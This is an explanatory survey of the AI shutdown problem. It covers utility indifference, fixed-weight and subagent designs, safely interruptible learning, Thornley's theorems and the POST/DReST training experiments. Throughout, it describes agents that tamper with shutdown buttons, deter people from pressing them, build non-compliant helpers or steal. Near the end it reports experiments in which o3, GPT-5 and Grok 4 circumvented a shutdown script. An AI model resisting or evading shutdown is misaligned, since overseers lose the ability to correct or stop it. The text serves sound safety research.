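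An agent that does foresee the resets reasons backwards. Before the tenth moment it would wait, because waiting is worth 9.4 and starting the task is worth 9. Before the ninth, it would start the task, because waiting once would lead it to wait again, which is worth only 0.1 × 9.4 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 8.86. Before the eighth, it would wait, knowing that it would start straight afterwards. The pattern alternates, so with ten moments the agent starts immediately, and with eleven it waits once.

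| Choice of weights | Weight on "never pressed" at the start | The same weight before the last moment | What happens to the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on a press at each moment | 0.35 | 0.9 | The agent takes down the cranes at once |
| 0.9 on "never pressed" in total | 0.9 | 0.99 | The agent starts the task at once |
| Reset to 0.9 and 0.1 each time | 0.9 | 0.9 | The agent starts at once if it foresees the resets, and otherwise keeps waiting |

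None of these choices makes the agent wait once and then act, as the agent with one moment does. The delay persists when waiting lowers the score very little. If each wait lowers it by only 0.05, all three agents wait for all ten moments.

Resetting also gives the agent a reason to change its own code. Without the later resets, it would wait once and then start, which is worth 9.4 instead of 9, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to remove them. Arbital warns of this inconsistency over time. The other two choices avoid it because they use one throw of the die and one utility function for the whole period.

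### Successors under fixed weights

On the construction site, software that ignores the button saves 0.1 under U_N and loses 1,000 under U_S. At q = 0.9, the weighted saving is 0.09 and the weighted loss is 100, so the fixed-weight agent refuses the software. It would accept it only if q exceeded about 0.9999. An agent with a compensation term would accept it for any saving, because the term cancels the loss.

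This protection covers only what U_S measures. If U_S counted only cars, a helper that makes engines would not be covered. The protection also ends after the last moment at which the button can be pressed. In Taylor's one-moment design, an agent that has seen the button stay up at t maximises U_N alone, so it has no reason to give a shutdown button to any helper it builds later. With ten moments, the protection lasts until the tenth has passed.

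A helper may also obey the button while discouraging people from pressing it. Suppose a helper with a plain switch yields 0.1 more under U_N than one with fixed weights. The plain-switch helper shuts down when the button goes down, but it prefers to keep running, so it frightens people away from the button. This lowers the score under U_N by 0.05 and doesn't change it under U_S. The fixed-weight agent gives no weight to the prevented presses, so it sees a net gain of 0.05 and builds the plain-switch helper. In ordinary worlds, the helper then prevents real presses.

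The fourth requirement is only that successors obey shutdown commands, and this helper obeys them. A designer who also wants successors not to interfere with the button has to make U_N or U_S penalise that interference, or require successors to have a safe design of their own.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

These designs assume an agent that already understands its world and plans ahead. A reinforcement-learning agent discovers by trial and error which actions earn reward, so interruptions can distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent this.

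Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The designers want it to judge each job as if the interruptions never happened. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, whereas in the shutdown problem nobody trusts U_N to be correct.

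"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's actions, which looks to the agent like its own choice to stop. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the actions it chooses for itself tend towards those that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each state s. After earning a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards

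r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. The calculation uses the best next action even if an interruption forces the robot to take another. Leaving out γ, going outside gets credit for 1, the value of carrying a box, whether or not it rains.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates using the action the agent takes next. If a human shuts the robot down half the time, the credit for going outside falls towards 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa are safely interruptible when there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying every action.

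An agent that people always interrupt in the same place might never learn what else it could do there. So each press interrupts the agent only with probability θ, which rises towards 1. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. Presses are therefore most likely to fail early on, when the agent knows least. One press in ten fails on the hundredth visit, and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth.

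### A universal learner and its blind spot

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. The agent is related to Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment and plans for the ones that fit its experience. Orseau and Armstrong reject AIXI because, without extra exploration, it may never learn to act well. The agent they use instead, by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, follows the best plan for the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes explores at random.

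They make this agent explore more often, which lets θ rise faster. After a million steps, about 93 per cent of presses would take effect, compared with about 62 per cent on the schedule needed for the original exploration rate. They also keep the agent's plan fixed between periods of exploration. They prove that, in every deterministic computable environment, the agent's average shortfall from the best uninterrupted behaviour tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning, because it allows occasional large mistakes as long as they become rare.

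Arbital objects that these agents tolerate interruptions only because they cannot represent them. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always take the best action next, so it never learns to expect a forced one. Arbital describes AIXI as interruptible for the same reason, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. An agent that understood that being switched off reduces its reward could anticipate an interruption before experiencing one. Arbital also points out that the agents in the paper can't rewrite their own code, so the result doesn't show that a more capable agent would keep its off-switch. *The Off-Switch Game* studies whether a robot's best policy lets a human turn it off, and distinguishes this from whether turning it off disturbs its learning.

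The objection limits what the result implies about advanced planners, but the theorems still hold for the algorithms they cover. Like the compensated agent, though, those algorithms fail to prepare for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every day. It should accept the interruption and also leave its work in good order beforehand, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

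### Asking what people would have chosen anyway

Armstrong's stratified indifference lets an agent plan for people's choices without treating its influence over them as a gain. In his example, people will later decide whether the agent follows utility function u or v. If the agent doesn't interfere, each choice has a probability of 0.5. The agent also holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning. If it wins, it can use the money to raise whichever function it is following to 1. Otherwise u is 0 and v is 0.5.

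Without interference, the agent expects 0.1 if people choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if they choose v, an average of 0.325. It could instead use the lottery trick again and arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Then u is 1 whenever people choose u, and v is 0.5 whenever they choose v. An agent that still weights each choice at 0.5, but calculates each expected utility conditional on that choice, values this arrangement at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

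Stratified indifference divides the possible worlds according to what people would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. It then keeps each world under that function, whatever people end up choosing:

score(a) = P(u by default) × E[u given a, in worlds where people would have chosen u] + P(v by default) × E[v given a, in worlds where people would have chosen v].

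The ticket wins one time in ten in both groups, and the trick can't move winning tickets between them. In the first group, u still averages 0.1. In the second, people now choose u whenever the ticket wins, so the agent spends the money on u and v stays at 0.5. With the trick, the agent scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, slightly less than the 0.325 it gets by leaving people alone.

An action that raised u to 1 in every world and left v at 0.5 would still score 0.75, even if it also made people less likely to choose u. The agent can therefore raise its score by improving results under either function, but not by making people's choice between the functions depend on whether the world is a lucky one.

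This rule has a weakness when it is applied to a shutdown button. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and people press the button because the agent has started drugging them. They wouldn't have pressed it if the agent had done nothing, so the rule assigns that world to U_N. The agent would obey the press when it came, but beforehand it would prefer to rewrite itself so that it carries on despite the press. Armstrong acknowledges this instability and suggests adding compensatory rewards to remove it. The policy counterfactual that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe has a similar drawback. Both rules discount the presses that the agent's own behaviour provokes, and those are the main reason programmers install a shutdown button.

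## Designs without a single switched utility function

The indifference designs all join two utility functions and then try to make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Three theorems by Thornley are the main reason to consider a different approach. They show that an agent can have reason to tamper with its button even if it has little in common with an expected-utility maximiser.

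### Three theorems

Thornley assumes that the agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete courses of events. In the First Theorem, the agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button stays up, and to cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

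The proof uses six conditions, three of which help to tell the designs apart:

1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. Better Chances: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers a higher chance of getting the one it prefers.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button for its own sake.

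The remaining conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences, and doesn't care how probability is divided among lotteries it is indifferent between.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare. It keeps Option Set Independence and transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either ranks one higher or counts them as exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that can have a short or long life and discover from zero to five facts in either. For lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer, so each short life can tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, at most 6 are therefore ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. The balance that a plain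 switch needs between the task and shutdown is one of these ties.

Tampering usually takes time and energy, which can deter it, but the Third Theorem shows that this deterrent is weaker for more patient agents. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it stops right after finding 50 facts or spends one more step finding nothing. Then it would rather find nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than find 50 and stop. It would therefore give up all 50 facts to prevent the button from being pressed. A more patient agent would give up more. Making the agent less patient would reduce the problem, but an agent with little patience is of little use.

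Thorstad objects that the First Theorem relies on unconditional preferences. An agent might prefer to keep working but still respect a request to stop, just as his dog would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk but drops it when asked. In his reply, Thornley doubts that anyone could check whether training had given a machine such preferences. People can reward an agent for not blocking the button, but it might learn a separate aversion to each method of blocking they tested, rather than a general one. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

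### What each indifference design gives up

A plain switch meets all the theorems' conditions, so they apply to it. Thornley notes that Armstrong's compensation term violates Option Set Independence. The term makes shutting down worth as much as carrying on, so the agent's ranking of shutdown depends on its other prospects.

The fixed-weight design with the hidden die meets the First Theorem's conditions, because it uses an ordinary utility function, but it doesn't fit the theorem's setting, which assumes that tampering leaves the prospects within each state of the button unchanged. Suppose the die has a one-in-a-million chance of showing a, the result that holds the button up. If the agent leaves the button alone and it stays up half the time, the chance of a given an unpressed button is two in a million. If the agent blocks the button so that it stays up nine times in ten, that chance falls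 to about 1.1 in a million. Blocking makes unpressed worlds more common, but it reduces the fraction of them in which the die shows a, the ones the agent cares about, by the same factor.

If designers use do(·) without a die, the agent violates Better Chances, because it doesn't find an action more attractive when the better result becomes more probable. Thornley thinks an agent must satisfy Better Chances to act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty, which fits with the bad bets that this agent makes.

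### Living with a preference about shutdown

Some designers accept that the agent will have a preference about the button. Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking agents want it pressed, and if one misbehaved to get itself shut down, its designers would rebuild it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the agent might also do serious harm to make sure nobody can turn it on again. Rebuilding would help little in that case, because the agent's first attempt may do the damage.

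Designers could also make the agent impatient by giving it less reward for later results. By the Third Theorem, it would then give up less to influence a future button press. It would also be less useful, and people would have to ensure that tampering required a larger sacrifice than the agent was still willing to make.

### Outcomes that are neither ranked nor equal

John Wentworth's forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that the behaviour people want from the agent violates Completeness. In outcomes A1 and A2 the button is up, and in B it is down. A useful agent will spend resources to get A2 instead of A1, but if it is also safe, it won't spend any to move between B and either of them, in either direction. It can't count B as equal to both A1 and A2, because it would then have to count A1 and A2 as equal to each other, and it prefers A2. So for this agent, at least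 one of them is neither better than, worse than nor equal to B. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

People have preferences like this too. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of a customer who can't rank pistachio ice cream against mint, and still can't when the mint has chocolate chips added. But the customer always picks mint with chips over plain mint.

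Incompleteness alone doesn't protect the button. Wentworth describes an agent that makes two commitments in advance. In some worlds where it would have got A1, it will have the button pressed. In equally many worlds where people would have pressed the button, it will prevent them and get A2. With made-up figures, the result could be:

| Outcome | Without the commitments | With them |
|---|---|---|
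| Button up, A1 | 40% | 20% |
| Button up, A2 | 20% | 40% |
| Button down, B | 40% | 40% |

The agent has more A2 and less A1, and the button is pressed as often as before. But in 40 per cent of worlds, the button's state is the opposite of what people would have chosen. This is called trammelling. A reader asked why this matters if the total number of presses stays the same, and the answer in the discussion was that people can no longer choose when the button is pressed.

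Another commenter questioned whether the problem is well defined. In their example, an AI whose job is to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. This does the AI's job, but it also bribes the owner not to press the button. Somebody else suggested looking inside the AI to see whether the effect on the button had counted in favour of the plan. The first commenter replied that judging an agent's intentions is also a deep problem. The designs that follow are meant to avoid needing a definition of manipulation.

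### Two subagents that must agree

In 2024, Wentworth and David Lorell proposed building the agent from two subagents. One pursues U_N and plans as if the button will not be pressed, while the other pursues U_S and plans as if it will be. The agent takes an action only if both subagents accept it.

Neither subagent gains by tampering, because each treats the button's state as settled. Each can also let the other take over in the case it regards as impossible, since it expects to lose nothing by doing so. They can therefore agree in advance that U_N will govern if the button stays up and U_S if it goes down. Neither gains by trammelling either, as long as each imagines the button being set from outside, because rearranging which worlds contain presses doesn't change what happens when something else holds the button up.

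This resembles the fixed-weight design, but the two can disagree about what to do before the press. Suppose the agent on the construction site can rent extra machinery, install software that lets people stop the existing machines, or do both. These invented figures show the change from doing nothing:

| Plan | U_N | U_S | Weighted sum at q = 0.5 | Two subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent machinery | +3 | −1 | +1 | Veto |
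| Install software | −0.1 | +1,000 | +499.95 | Veto |
| Do both | +2.9 | +999 | **+500.95** | **Accept** |

The weighted sum would rank any of the plans above doing nothing. If the subagents vote on one action at a time, they reject both actions, including a safety measure that has almost no downside, so they need to be able to bargain over packages of actions.

In return, the programmers no longer have to match the scales of U_N and U_S, because multiplying every U_S value by a thousand doesn't change any of the vetoes. The veto also blocks some trades that a weighted sum would make, such as building the army of disobedient helpers. The subagent with U_S would reject that army if it made things worse under U_S than doing nothing, however much it increased U_N.

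The weights are arguably still there in another form. If the subagents bargain over complete plans, can choose between them at random and never pass up a plan that both prefer, the plan they settle on also maximises some weighted sum of their two scores. The bargaining rule and the default (what happens if they can't agree) now determine the weights. The default matters a great deal because, if the army already exists and the default is to leave it alone, the subagent with U_N can veto disbanding it. Because each subagent still plans as if something else sets the button, the pair will also accept any bad bet that looks good to both of them.

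### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley deliberately gives up Completeness and does not use U_S. A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

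Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, in case people fail to give the agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both tasks depend on complicated human preferences. For example, it's acceptable for an agent to stay switched on by pleasing its user, but not by manipulating them. POST doesn't refer to that distinction, so he expects it to be easier to train.

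"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Wentworth instead uses a lack of preference to mean that the agent won't give up either option to gain the other. Thornley needs to get from random choice to this unwillingness to trade, which he does in four steps.

1. A competent agent never completely rules out being shut down early or late, whatever it does. Its real choices are therefore between lotteries that cover the same set of lengths.
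2. An agent that has no preference between several results won't pay to make one more likely than another. Imagine an ice cream shop that picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel.
3. It follows that if one option is at least as good as another at every length, and better at some length, the agent chooses it, however the options affect the chance of each length. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
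4. Resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. Allowing shutdown therefore usually does at least as well at every length and better at some, so the agent allows it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A version of a case from the philosopher James Joyce shows why that step might seem doubtful. Somebody demands $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner comes back to an intact windscreen or a broken one, they will wish they hadn't paid. Still, they should pay, because paying makes a broken windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the owner prefers an intact windscreen, whereas an agent with POST has no preference between a long life and a short one. The reply works if the agent lacks that preference in the sense Wentworth uses. Choosing at random in training is evidence of this but doesn't establish it.

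### From Neutrality to a score

Neutrality often leaves a choice open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late, so neither wins at every length. Thornley therefore derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. For an option X, the agent calculates

score(X) = Σ u_l(X_l),

where X_l is what X leads to if the agent shuts down after l steps, u_l is the expected utility of that, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given X. Leaving out those probabilities removes the reason to influence them. In the example, the quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

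To add the terms up, the designers have to put the different lengths on a common scale. They can do this by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles. They can also make it act as if one length were half as likely as another, by counting each dollar at that length as 50 cents. These scales, one for each possible shutdown time, play the same role as the fixed weights, and in both designs somebody has to choose the numbers. An agent with fixed weights needs an extended die to handle several button moments, while Neutrality+ covers any finite number of them from the start.

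### A costly way to delay shutdown

In Thornley's example, a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to get a second step. For the fixed-weight agent in the last row, suppose U_N counts paperclips, U_S gives 4 for shutting down, and q is 0.5.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
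| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | **1.8** |
| Score under Neutrality+ | **4** | 2 |
| Score with fixed weights | **3.5** | 3 |

A simple paperclip maximiser resists shutdown, but the other two agents allow it because neither counts the better chance of a second step as a gain.

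The two designs can lead to different choices when the agent would learn something from surviving. Suppose the agent thinks that if it resists and is still running, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 under Neutrality+, so the agent resists. With fixed weights, the agent imagines that something else is holding the button up, so its survival is no longer evidence of its own power, and it still allows shutdown.

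Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. Surviving after *allowing* shutdown is also good news, since it suggests that people will leave the agent alone. If surviving a serious effort to resist is a sign of power, surviving a feeble effort is a stronger sign. In his figures, an agent that barely tries expects 11 paperclips if it survives, so it prefers barely trying to making a serious attempt, even though barely trying raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This argument works for an agent that reasons consistently about its own strength, but it doesn't help if a small effort is enough to defeat the button.

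The same reliance on evidence leads the agent to try to manage the news, as Soares and colleagues found with the compensated agent. In an example adapted from theirs, a coin decides whether an agent has a chance to earn an extra $3. If the agent gets that chance, people will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only in the profitable case. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings, given late shutdown, from $2.50 to about $3.33, so the agent builds it if it is free. At equal scales, the agent would still build it for any price below about 42 cents. With fixed weights, the robot adds nothing because it can't make the profitable case more likely.

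Thornley answers that such commitments usually require the agent to sacrifice something, and that people can make the sacrifice larger. The agent will also choose the method that requires the least sacrifice. This will probably be an obvious one, since the agent gains nothing by hiding to avoid shutdown, so people can notice and switch it off. If the method is secret instead, he expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down after any news except the very best. That is fairly safe, but the agent would get little work done because it would usually shut itself down.

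In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Thornley had answered the trammelling objection by arguing that trammelling can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse existing ones. Since the agent already prefers not to resist at a cost, it won't start doing so. That protects the button in the moment. But Wentworth's example involves commitments made before the news arrives, much like the robot's, and for those Thornley's later paper relies on cost and visibility for protection.

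### Carelessness and preparation

Because the agent ignores the chance of being shut down, it will risk shutdown for a small gain. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Honest work gives it a 99 per cent chance of continuing and earning another $100, while stealing gives it a 1 per cent chance. Its user can expect about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. Yet under Neutrality+, honest work scores 1 + 101 = 102 and theft scores 2 + 102 = 104, so the agent steals. A fixed-weight agent would also steal if U_S did not penalise theft.

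Thornley replies that an agent that steals will still let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing and try again as often as necessary. He argues that only its neutrality about shutdown has to be right the first time. This is a good argument when the first mistake is as small as a stolen dollar, but it is weaker if the agent can do something irreversible before anybody reaches the button.

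The agent might also block the button by accident. In Thornley's example, it builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. The fixed-weight agent, which might park a truck in front of its button, needs the same precaution.

An agent that is neutral about shutdown can still be careful about its own safety. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot might have to choose between crossing a busy road immediately and waiting. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count as a shorter life. Crossing immediately gives an even chance of a utility of 4 or 0, for an average of 2, while waiting gives 3 for certain, so the robot waits.

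The clearest reason to keep the two-function switch is that some work has to happen after a press or in preparation for one. U_S can reward lowering the cranes and making helper machines stop. A POST agent has no second function, so if it cares only about finishing the building, it will use the last of its fuel on the building. If the designers also penalize leaving the cranes up, whatever the trajectory's length, the agent would prepare, because it gives weight to an early shutdown. Thornley considers this an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which plan as if nobody will ever stop them. But the designers still have to describe a safe stop, which is much of what makes U_S hard to write.

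Thornley expects an agent to make helpers by copying itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that wasn't neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for. This reasoning doesn't cover helpers unlike the agent, such as a simple crane controller that ignores the stop signal. A good U_S would penalise such a controller.

### Training agents to be neutral

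Thornley and colleagues tested a method for training agents to satisfy POST in small grids. An agent moves up, down, left or right, collecting coins worth 1, 2 or 3. In the main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a square with a shutdown-delay button, which adds four more. The best short run collects the coin worth 2, and the best long run collects the coin worth 3.

An ordinary reward for coins teaches the agent to delay shutdown every time. The new reward, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), pays less for a length the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays a series of 64 runs in the same grid. On the ith run, a coin of value c earns

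0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect at the chosen length. Suppose the first two runs were both short. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't simply take turns. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward does both perfectly.

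They trained ten agents per reward function, each on 131,072 runs, with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. The agents stored their choices in a table instead of a neural network. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how unpredictable the choice of length is. With two lengths, it ranges from 0, for an agent that always picks the same one, to 1, for an agent that picks each half the time.

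| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

An agent that picked the same length about 97 times in 100 would have a neutrality score of 0.199. The DReST agents split their choices almost evenly between lengths, and they learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents. Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" was small.

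That conclusion depends on how Thornley and colleagues define usefulness. An agent that takes the short run half the time and collects the best coin available counts as fully useful, but it averages 2.5 in coins, while an agent that always delays shutdown gets 3. The researchers chose this definition because rewarding the larger total would teach the agent to prefer long runs. The loss may not carry over to real use, where the agent is supposed to stop choosing lengths at random. A coin-collecting task can't settle Thorstad's complaint about the safety tax, which concerns performance in general.

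Designers of a more advanced agent may not know m, the most it could achieve at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by m. They set one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that scores 0.5 can still pick the same length about 89 per cent of the time, so the argument for neutrality would have to hold even when the agent chooses between lengths as if by tossing a heavily biased coin. Thornley and colleagues think it does, since an agent willing to toss a biased coin has no good reason to give anything up to bias it further.

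The agents chose between guaranteed outcomes and could delay shutdown just by visiting a square. They never had to decide whether to give something up for a better chance of delay, the choice in the paperclip example. The experiments therefore support POST more than the step from POST to Neutrality. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Thornley and colleagues still list neural networks, unfamiliar grids and buttons that work only some of the time as future work. They also plan to test whether agents built on language models refuse to give anything up to shift between options they choose at random.

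### Language models and explicit utility functions

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so a designer can't install a compensation term or a pair of fixed weights. Thornley counts this against Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals, which specify a utility function but no way to instil it. DReST has an advantage here because it works with policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible algorithms don't belong to that family. Other researchers trained agents in a grid designed to test interruption. An agent that used a relative of Q-learning allowed shutdown, while one that used a policy-gradient method learned to resist it.

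Existing tests give little sign that one stable goal determines how language models respond to shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt also explained how to let the shutdown happen.

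A maximiser with a fixed goal of finishing the problems would have had no reason to change its behaviour when somebody worded the request more clearly. These models seem to have been weighing conflicting instructions, which is closer to Thorstad's dog than to the coffee robot. But all three models date from 2025, and the task was short and harmless. A system that pursues one goal over weeks might become more like the agents in the theorems, and how it ranked a longer life against a shorter one would then depend on its training.
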